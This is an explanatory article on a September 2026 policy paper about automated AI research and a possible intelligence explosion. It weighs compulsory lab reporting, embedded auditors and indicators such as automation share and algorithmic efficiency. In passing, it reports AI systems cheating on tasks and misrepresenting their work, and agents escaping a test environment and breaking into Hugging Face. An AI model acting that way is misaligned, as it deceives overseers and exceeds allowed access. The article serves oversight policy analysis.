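# Reporting rules and embedded auditors for AI labs in the September 2026 intelligence-explosion paper

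## The September 2026 paper and its requests to governments

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues, is a short policy paper about what might happen as AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. Its 22 authors want governments to find out how far this has already gone inside AI companies, to develop ways of slowing or redirecting it, and to prepare society in case it moves very fast. For the first task, their proposals include compulsory company reporting and independent auditors working inside some of the companies.

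The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy (CASP), part of the University of Cambridge, published the paper on September 28, 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, released its own one-page summary the same day. The paper is also on the preprint server arXiv, in a version revised on October 27.

### The authors

Chan of GovAI is listed first and Sören Mindermann of CASP last. Both names have an asterisk, which usually marks a lead or corresponding author. Among the other authors, Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto), Yoshua Bengio (Montréal) and Andrew Barto (Massachusetts Amherst) have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Winter is a legal scholar, Hilary Greaves is a philosopher at Oxford, and Anton Korinek is an economist who works at both the University of Virginia and the AI company Anthropic. Several others are from policy organizations,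 including the Foundation for American Innovation, Forethought and the AI Policy Institute.

Several authors hold senior posts at companies that develop AI. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Dawn Song is listed under the University of California, Berkeley, but she is also Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*. No author lists Google or xAI as an affiliation.

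Stan reports that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so Pachocki's and Clark's participation does not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to accepting an auditor or filing a report.

### How AI research could feed on itself

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. It is well under way at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. At Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The company also estimates that its systems completed 1% of its research and development work on their own in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues rely on both figures, but they also note that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or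 misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

Labs usually use a new AI system in their own research before anyone outside the company can use it. Because of this practice, called internal deployment, outsiders may not notice automation as it happens. A regulator who studies only the products on sale would miss the systems being used internally.

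The idea of an "intelligence explosion" dates from the mid-1960s, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better machine. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on repetition, with each system creating the next. Chan and colleagues define Good's phrase by speed, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

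The paper focuses on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. AI can also help design better chips, but a new chip requires years of manufacturing and construction before it can be used for research. A better training method or model can be fed back into research almost at once.

The loop has two steps. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to the lab's effective workforce. The larger workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge it again. To show how large the first step could be, Chan and colleagues divide the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model generates on a task that takes a person one working day. They get the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error in either direction. Frontier labs now employ thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as human experts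 and cost no more to run than today's. It counts only working days, so it doesn't account for whether that many researchers could do useful work at once.

Older technologies have loops of this kind too. Better computer chips, for example, run the tools that engineers use to design the next chips. On this account, people limited the speed of those loops because they did most of the work. As AI replaces people in more of the steps, each software advance speeds up more of the process.

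Several frictions could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute (computing hardware and processing time) and training needs data, and the supply of both may grow too slowly. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Others take a long time no matter who does them, such as a training run, which can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on these frictions mixed and partly indirect. For instance, the limited data on compute suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they must. In their main calculation, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, assuming that diminishing returns are the only bottleneck.

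Not everyone sees a loop in current practice. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from a research center at Georgetown University, describes both Good's picture and a more mundane one, in which AI tools help human researchers as the spreadsheet helped people who worked on paper. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far fall short of what an explosion would need, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Events since September have favored Good's picture. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace of progress because of AI, which is still far slower than years of progress in months. In November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed that threshold.

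### Three priorities

The policy part of the paper has three headings, and the reporting rules and auditors come under the first.

The paper's first priority for governments is visibility into how far AI research has been automated and how this is affecting the pace of progress and human oversight.

The second request is to develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues consider measures that would affect the research itself, such as safety conditions for continued development, options to pause particular work in data centers, and isolated computing environments that an AI system could not escape. They also discuss subsidies for safety research and for neglected areas of medicine, and agreements between countries to lower the risk of conflict. They warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow every company except the one it favors.

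The third priority, adapting, includes emergency plans for a loss of control over AI or a shock to the labor market, better defenses against AI-assisted biological attacks, and safeguards to keep governments' own use of AI within the law. Chan and colleagues argue that these preparations have to start early because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build.

Reporting and auditing, which fall under the first priority, are ways of gathering information. A government could adopt that whole priority and still have no power to slow down a single experiment, because the measures for slowing research belong to the second. The second priority depends on the first, since a government can hardly decide when to slow research if it cannot see how fast the work is going.

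### What companies would report

Chan and colleagues sort the information into three groups, according to what a government would use it for.

- **Likelihood.** The first group would help to settle whether a software-driven explosion can happen. It covers how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes hold back progress. It also covers how a company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. Economists need that division to estimate whether extra research effort outruns diminishing returns.
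- **Onset.** The second group would show whether an explosion has begun. The examples are the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of AI progress, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms.
- **Oversight and loss of control.** The third group covers how a company decides to widen internal deployment, where and how it uses AI in high-stakes research decisions, and how people oversee those systems. Reports of incidents involving internal systems belong here too.

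Almost every request in the first group follows from a friction described above. Where Chan and colleagues lacked the data to settle a point, they ask for that data, most of which exists only inside the labs. Some labs voluntarily publish a few of these figures, but coverage is uneven. Chan, Padarath and colleagues had made a related complaint in March 2026 in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, writing that the existing data are mostly capability benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much automation happens in practice.

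The second group lacks a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and their co-authors concede in an endnote that such a definition is "tricky" and leave it to future work. So even if a company reported its automation share and rate of progress accurately, the government would have no agreed level at which to conclude that an explosion had started.

The third group differs from the others because much of it consists of procedures and events. A regulator can track a percentage from quarter to quarter much more easily than a description of how a company decides which systems to trust with which decisions. This is one reason to want someone inside the company who can compare the description with what people do.

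### How firm the requests are

Chan and colleagues are more emphatic about the goal than the means. They write that policymakers "should urgently" obtain visibility, but only that they "should consider" making companies report the most important indicators and procedures in a standard form, both to governments and to outside auditors. The requirements "could cover" the three groups of information. They also say policymakers should consider funding independent bodies to build the capacity to measure such things.

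Chan and colleagues propose embedded auditors more tentatively than reporting rules. They say policymakers should also consider "more extensive ways" to see into the research, and give embedded auditors as one of two examples. Governments could require independent third parties, such as "accredited private auditors or government evaluation bodies," to evaluate AI systems before internal deployment, or to be present within "certain AI companies" to audit or supervise research.

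GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the one-page summary, is firmer than the paper. It lists "supervising frontier AI companies through embedded auditors" first among the ways to obtain visibility, ahead of the reporting of indicators. It no longer offers a choice between auditing and supervising or mentions private auditors, and it changes "certain AI companies" to "frontier AI companies." The phrase "such as by" still marks the measures as examples, but someone who read only the summary would take embedded auditors for the main request, when in the paper they are one illustration of a further step.

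Some press coverage went further in the same direction. In *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, written for the Korean news site inews24, 정 (2026) described the proposal as one for regulators to keep resident supervisors inside the companies. The paper's wording allows this, but it equally allows a private firm with the right accreditation. The misreading is understandable because the two models that Chan and colleagues cite from other industries, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks, are both US government agencies. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, kept closer to the text by referring to "independent evaluators," but mentioned compulsory reporting only for incidents, which are one item in the third group.

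The paper contains no statutory language and is addressed to "policymakers" in general, without naming a country, legislature or agency that should act. The measures could take the form of a statute, a regulation, a condition on a license or government contract, or perhaps an agreement that companies sign under pressure. Companies could refuse some of these much more easily than others.

Chan and colleagues also do not say how often companies should report. If years of progress can fit into months, as they argue, an annual report could arrive after the event it was meant to reveal. They propose no penalty for a report that is late, incomplete or false. They also do not say whether an embedded auditor would have access to code, experiment records and staff or only to documents that the company selects, or whether the auditor could delay a risky experiment. It is also unclear who would appoint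 and pay a private auditing firm, which would have a reason to be lenient if it depended on the lab for its fees.

Chan and colleagues think the stronger requirements are "likely most warranted" for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold. They do not propose a figure for that threshold.

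## The argument for compulsory disclosure

Chan and colleagues give their reasons for reporting rules in several different parts of the paper. Put in order, the reasons form an argument with four premises:

1. Automating AI research might sharply accelerate AI progress.
2. Evidence of the acceleration would appear inside AI companies first, because they use new systems in their own research before releasing them.
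3. Voluntary disclosure and present law do not bring that evidence to governments.
4. Policy made after the acceleration begins would come too late.

The conclusion is that governments should compel disclosure now. Most of the public dispute is about the first premise, but the conclusion depends only on a weak version of it.

### Whether automation could accelerate progress

The main objections to the first premise are frictions that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The best studied is diminishing returns, which economists have measured in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues reply with estimates from three subfields of AI. These suggest that a fully automated workforce would grow fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, but in two of the three subfields the margin of error includes the opposite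 result.

Compute is harder to dismiss as a bottleneck. Labs test ideas on small models, but the results may reveal little about what works in the largest ones, so experiments may have to grow as the models do. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and automated research might find better ways to do so, but nobody knows how far this can go. The supply of internet text is also on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, labs get around this by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research partly suits this approach because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. Biology suits it less because the feedback comes from slow, costly experiments.

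Chan and colleagues answer the objection that some tasks resist automation by citing an economic model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. But Clark notes in his newsletter, *Import AI 456*, that in the same model, fully automating software research alone only just reaches the threshold for explosive economic growth. This weakens their reply, because the September paper is mainly about an explosion driven by software alone.

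Finally, training runs take a long time. Labs can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs, but there is no direct evidence on how much time this would save.

CSET found the same uncertainty among experts. Its report came out of a closed workshop in July 2025, where people from frontier labs, government, universities and civil society spent a day and a half on the subject. They kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

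- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share here too, but each advance contributes too little to the next one, and capabilities level off.
- **Amdahl's law.** This rule from computer science holds that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the whole. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, for example, but people still have to devise new research programs.
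- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very rapid, but it keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

The participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that it justified preparing now.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) give the fullest account of how AI researchers divide on the question, in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers to an interview, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Field alone developed the categories for the analysis, and an AI model helped sort the participants' positions.

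Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. But 16 of the transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while the academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Participants offered various explanations for this split, including that lab staff had watched earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where anyone who raises the subject risks being taken for a crackpot. Some skeptics pointed out that labs have investors to impress.

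The sample is small and not random, and people who find the subject important were probably more willing to talk. The interviews are also more than a year old, and participants then described AI systems that could handle software tasks of an hour or two. Still, the split is a reason for disclosure. The people who can best observe automated research are employed by companies that profit from exciting claims about it, so outsiders have good reason to want figures that someone else has checked.

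Two well-known objections target something other than the first premise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI is transformative. They argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capabilities improve. This develops the position of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Hospitals and courts could take years to absorb new systems even if the labs produced them every few weeks. So their view is compatible with a sharp acceleration inside the labs, and they list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects on which society needs evidence. That doesn't commit them to compulsory reporting, but they don't object to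 its goal.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is much more dismissive of the labs' warnings. In a mid-September interview covered in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he put the risk of this happening by 2030 at zero. He explained his reasoning more clearly in a long interview with Ezra Klein, which The New York Times published as a podcast on September 23, five days before the September paper. As Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'*, Huang described loss of control as two engineering problems: isolating AI agents during tests and telling them which methods are off limits. He said labs that cannot control a product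 should not ship it, and if they cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down."

Huang was talking about catastrophe, not the speed of research. AI could compress years of progress into months without destroying anything, so the first premise may still be true even if he is right about extinction. His remedy also requires finding out whether a lab can contain its experiments before shutting it down, and outsiders lack that information. Much of the interview concerned OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were internal, so a rule about shipping products would not have stopped them. Huang told Klein that he supports third-party safety auditors, but a week earlier he had told a business conference that "we don't need any new laws," as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“We don’t need any new laws,”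 Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. He seems to want auditors without a new law requiring them.

### How probable the acceleration must be

Chan and colleagues claim only that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the stakes are high. Whether this is enough depends on the cost of what they ask for. Let *p* be the probability of a sharp acceleration, *q* the chance that early information would lead to a better response, *L* the harm that the better response would prevent, and *C* the cost of disclosure. In terms of expected value, disclosure is worthwhile if

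*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the acceleration has a 5% probability, that the disclosed information would improve the response to it in one case out of ten, and that disclosure costs companies and governments $100 million. The rule would pay for itself if the better response prevented more than $20 billion of harm. That is a small amount compared with the harm that could come from disrupting whole labor markets, so someone who thinks an explosion unlikely can still accept the argument. The same reasoning would not justify halting AI research at a probability of 5%, because a halt would cost vastly more.

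A bare possibility is not enough to justify disclosure, however. If *q* is close to zero, because nobody could interpret the figures or nobody would act on them, disclosure is a waste of money however high the probability. Disclosure would also take staff time and require a company to hand over some of its most valuable secrets.

Some of the information would be useful even if the first premise were false. Reports of incidents with internal systems matter at any speed of progress, and evidence that research is *not* accelerating would weaken the case for more burdensome rules.

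### What outsiders can see

The second premise would fail if people outside the labs could work out what was happening from public information. They have three main sources.

Anyone can test a released model on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. A January 2026 CSET report arranges the tasks of AI research as a ladder, from software engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting a research strategy. At the time, CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, which full automation would require. A realistic test at that level would need a lab's own code and experiment records. Outsiders also cannot benchmark a system that the company has not released, and a high score doesn't show how much of a lab's work the system does.

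Prices give some indication of the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better software accounts for much of the fall, but cheaper hardware also contributes, and companies may cut prices just to win customers. Even a perfect measure of software progress would not show whether people or AI systems had made the discoveries.

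Headcounts and job advertisements are more direct evidence of whether a lab is automating its research. If a lab stopped hiring junior engineers but kept recruiting senior scientists, it might be expecting to automate the junior work. But CSET warns that this evidence could come late, because a company can sideline its researchers well before it dismisses them.

Outsiders would learn even less if labs stopped releasing their best research systems. Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. The results section gives a lower figure: of the 20 who addressed the question clearly, half expected labs to keep the systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would vary or gave mixed answers. Field and colleagues do not explain the difference. The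 most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released system would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned that compute used to serve customers is not available for research. One of them guessed that $100,000 of compute might do as much as researchers paid a million dollars.

A delay of a few months before the public learns of a new model hardly matters at today's pace, but it could hide a great deal of progress during an intelligence explosion. There is a serious case that the public would never be far behind, even without compulsory disclosure. A startup founder in the study argued that labs have to raise billions of dollars every year, and that holding back a model is expensive when investors want to see revenue. Others expected staff to leak the news or companies to boast about it. But a lab could sell a weaker version and keep the full one, as some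 participants expected, and releasing a model does not reveal how the company made it.

### What companies volunteer

The third premise looks weaker than it did a year ago because Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of their own research automation in September 2026. Much of Chan and colleagues' paper depends on such figures. One can reasonably ask why governments should compel disclosures that companies have started to make voluntarily.

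One argument for compulsory disclosure is that the labs' voluntary statements are hard to compare. Anthropic gives a percentage of research and development work that its systems complete with only high-level supervision. OpenAI says people use AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. Google says it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task." A government could not tell from these statements which company had automated the most, or whether any of them was speeding up.

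A company that publishes voluntarily can also change its measure or stop publishing when the numbers become embarrassing. Companies that publish nothing are a bigger problem, since they may be the ones a government most needs to know about. A legal duty to report would cover them and could impose common definitions.

Compulsory disclosure also has drawbacks. A company required to file a figure under threat of penalties will probably have its lawyers interpret the requirement as narrowly as the law allows, and it may publish less of the informal detail that now makes voluntary reports useful. A poor measure would also be easy to write into law and hard to remove. These problems are stronger reasons to let an agency update the list of indicators than to keep disclosure voluntary.

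Chan and colleagues judge that the reporting requirements in existing law either do not adequately cover AI used in internal research or do not specify which indicators to report. CSET had reached much the same conclusion in January.

### Acting before the acceleration

The fourth premise rests largely on the fact that laws take a long time to pass. Suppose a legislature started work on the day AI research became fully automated and took one year to finish. By the formula in the September paper's main calculation, progress would by then be about 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and five months later it would be almost ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, so the first year might look manageable, and a further delay of a few months would be very damaging. The calculation leaves out every friction except diminishing returns, so it is closer to a worst case than a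 forecast.

The objection from Kapoor and colleagues is more relevant here than it was to the first premise. If institutions absorb new technology slowly, governments would have some time between an explosion inside the labs and its effects elsewhere. Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed about whether there would be such a lag. Some thought that a system able to do AI research would be good at almost everything else. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or long trial and error, before it could design materials or run a factory. CSET notes that this lag could leave time for policy. A lag would give less protection against purely digital dangers such as cyberattacks, or against a loss of control inside the lab.

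Acting early also has risks. One of Field and colleagues' participants, who had left a frontier lab, worried that limits could handicap useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A current lab researcher thought that any fixed threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" later.

Researchers with the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a way around this dilemma, which they call radical optionality. As Clark summarizes it, governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers that they might need in a crisis. Companies would first have to publish some information and report other information to a government agency, and auditors would then check whether it was true. Stronger rules could be written to take effect only if a specified event occurred. The proposal also includes protection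 for whistleblowers and money for technical staff in government who can interpret the reports.

Reporting rules suit this approach because they do not commit a government to any further response. But governments do not always use a power for its original purpose. The paper argues that powers to gather information are not easily abused, and it does not recommend a large expansion of emergency powers. Clark agrees with all of its recommendations but is not fully convinced by this argument. He notes that a sufficiently motivated government can devise a much more forceful version of a power than its drafters had in mind. Rules that agencies can change quickly may also reduce democratic legitimacy by leaving less room for public comment.

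These supporters have ties to the September paper. Clark co-wrote it, as did Winter, who is affiliated with the Institute for Law & AI.

### Whether disclosure would settle anything

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could still fail if the disclosed data turned out to be uninformative. The best reason to worry about this comes from CSET's workshop, where participants who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau both had ways to explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, those expecting a plateau could take it as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress could blame a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. If AI took over a larger share of research tasks, the latter group would see momentum, and the former would reply that the easy tasks had gone first.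 CSET concludes that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

The participants nevertheless agreed that collecting indicators would be highly valuable, and some indicators help distinguish between the competing views. If researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old kinds, that supports the expanding pie view. If a lab devotes a growing share of its experimental compute to experiments designed by AI, its managers evidently trust the AI's judgment about what is worth trying, which is one of the abilities skeptics expect to be hardest to automate. Neither fact would prove that an explosion was coming, but outsiders would have difficulty learning either one.

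Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that disclosure is also easier to agree on than the alternatives. Participants were divided on "red lines," meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. By contrast, almost all favored measures based on transparency, according to the abstract, and compulsory reporting on research automation was among the most common suggestions. The detailed results support only the narrower claim that five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked.

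A forecasting researcher in the study observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it. Reported indicators can have the same problem. The share of code that AI writes is easy to define and count, but it could reach 100% while people still made every important research decision.

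## What labs would report about the speed of automated research

How automated a lab looks depends heavily on the indicator. Chan and colleagues cite two figures for Anthropic. AI wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, but in August it completed only 26% of the company's research and development work with just high-level human supervision. These figures can both be right because coding is only one part of research, and an AI system can write nearly every line of a program while a person decides what the program should do and corrects it along the way.

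The September paper lists indicators but does not explain how to calculate them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the March paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, is more practical. It describes 14 metrics and discusses the feasibility, sensitivity and weaknesses of each. Chan and colleagues advise using the metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

### The share of research done by AI

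To calculate the share of research that AI does, a lab has to choose a unit of work and a rule for dividing the credit. Approved code is the easiest unit because software can count it. But AI makes code easier to produce, so people ask for more of it, including scripts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, contains a guess that engineers whose tools write 90% of their code become less than twice as productive.

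Counting finished tasks has a similar problem, since a corrected typo and a new training method would each count as one. A lab could instead weight each task by how long it would take a person. That comes closer to what a government wants to know, but someone would have to estimate those times, because AI did the work.

Even a well-weighted share is hard to convert into a speed. Suppose AI instantly does a share *s* of the work, measured in staff time, while people do the rest at their old pace. The work then takes 1 − *s* of the time it used to, so research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. By this formula, known as Amdahl's law, automating 26% of the work makes research at most 1.35 times as fast, and automating 80% makes it at most 5 times as fast.

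Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine points to the indicator but raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that if a single task that only people can do is holding back the rest, automating it could greatly accelerate progress while barely moving the metrics. A government that waited for a big jump in the share could miss the most important change.

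The March paper also suggests less direct evidence:

- **Staff surveys** ask researchers how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task. They are cheap, but people get used to good tools and raise their expectations. They may also forget to mention a gain once they no longer think of the automated task as part of their job.
- **Time-tracking software** can show researchers moving from writing code to directing AI systems and reviewing the results. A change in the company's priorities could produce the same shift, and staff may object to the monitoring.
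- **Headcounts** should eventually fall. Until then they may well rise, because AI makes each researcher more valuable for as long as some of the work still needs a person.

Progress speeds up by less than staff productivity does, and how much less is in dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's claim about the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. The post's author guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, and understands the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to imply about eightfold. The same survey result could therefore mean that the pace of progress has nearly doubled or that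 it has hardly changed.

OpenAI uses a different unit, reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Converting this to a share (3.1 days out of 4.1, or 76%) would not show that OpenAI has automated almost three times as much of its research as Anthropic. Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work completed, and it counts only work done with high-level supervision. A ratio of workdays measures how much labor the agents put in, not how closely people supervised them or how much of the output the company kept. It also depends on whether an agent's workday means eight hours of running time or the amount of work a person does in eight hours.

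For the same reasons, a government could not average the two figures to get one for the industry. It would first need an agreed standard that lists the research tasks, weights them, defines high-level supervision, and sets a rule for work that an agent does badly and a person redoes. Until then, the trend within one company is more useful. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% in five months is striking even if nobody can compare its level with OpenAI's, provided Anthropic counted the same kinds of work the same way each time.

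### The efficiency of algorithms

A lab might automate most of its research and still make discoveries at the old pace, so a government would also need to know how fast research is progressing. The September paper proposes tracking this through algorithmic efficiency.

The March paper calls its version compute efficiency, defined as the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a lab needed half as much compute this year as last year for the same benchmark score, the reduction is 50% and efficiency has doubled. Labs can calculate this for both training and running a model. The usual method is to compare models built with different compute budgets, and an accurate estimate may require training extra models that the company has no other use for. Epoch AI, a research organization outside the labs, combines capability scores with data on training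 compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from better software.

Regulators would do better to ask labs for the doubling time of training efficiency than for a yearly percentage reduction in training compute, because acceleration is easier to see in the doubling time. The September paper uses an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, which cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by about 84% a year. If progress became twice as fast, that yearly reduction would rise only to about 97.5%, while the doubling time would fall to 2.25 months.

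Chan and colleagues name two further weaknesses. Efficiency can improve while the best achievable score stays the same, so the metric may not show a plateau. It also does not show what caused an improvement. A lab that only bought more chips could appear to have better algorithms, because some methods work much better at larger scales. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one small scale and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute.

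New methods can also accelerate progress before AI does much of the research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index of benchmarks began growing 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Research automation can hardly have caused the change, since AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's approved code nine months later. But an alarm based only on the pace of progress would have gone off.

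### The division of research spending

The simplest spending indicator in the March paper is the capital share:

capital share = research compute costs ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI systems take over work from staff, spending should shift from salaries to compute. Labs already record both for their budgets and taxes, so calculating compute's share of the total, or the capital share, would cost little. But the share is easy to misread, because it also rises when compute gets more expensive or a lab does a larger training run. If a lab spends $4 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on staff, its capital share is 80%. If the price of compute then rises by a quarter, the share becomes 83%, even though AI does no more of the research than before.

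A more detailed metric, compute distribution, shows how a lab divides its compute among each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, AI systems used within the company, and services for customers. Internal use is the most revealing category because it includes coding and research agents. If it grows relative to customer use, the lab is probably automating its research and not just getting bigger.

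Compute is expensive enough that labs track it closely, but they don't all categorize it the same way. When a research agent launches an experiment, for example, the lab has to separate the compute that runs the agent from the compute that runs the experiment. Efficiency gains can also hide increases in automation. If each agent needs half as much compute, a lab can run twice as many agents without changing their share of its compute.

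This breakdown would tell a competitor how much compute a lab has and how productively the lab uses it. Many labs stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the spending metrics, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the companies but could hide a single lab pulling ahead.

The capital share also combines compute for experiments with compute for running AI researchers, which the September paper treats as separate items. Combining them makes the share much less useful for judging whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because of the mathematics of the feedback loop.

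### The returns to research effort

Economists who study innovation often use an equation that relates the speed of discovery to the amount of research. In the September paper's version,

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves. *E* is the effective amount of research labor. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder discoveries become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β, so more labor raises the growth rate and past progress lowers it.

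While people do the research, *E* can grow only as fast as labs hire. Under full automation it grows with the software. If AI researchers need half as much compute to run, the same computers can run twice as many of them, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate then becomes

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is smaller, each improvement makes the next one take longer. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ/β, so the dividing line is *r* = 1.

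More intuitively, when labor and software quality both grow at steady rates, *r* is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of labor. Under full automation, doubling quality doubles the labor, so progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 using historical data from three subfields of AI. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, quality has to double about 8.5 times. The paper rounds this up to nine and sets the first doubling at 4.5 months, the current pace. The total is

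4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. For example, if β stays at 1.01 but λ is only 0.73, *r* is about 0.73 and each doubling takes 21% longer. The table compares the two cases with *r* = 1, where the forces balance.

| Doubling of software quality | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.73 |
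|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.4 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 9.7 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 21 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | about 40 months | 98 months |

In the right-hand column, software still becomes about 500 times better, but this takes eight years, and progress slows throughout. The columns begin identically and the second doubling differs by only two months, so early measurements would have to be quite precise to show which path a lab was on.

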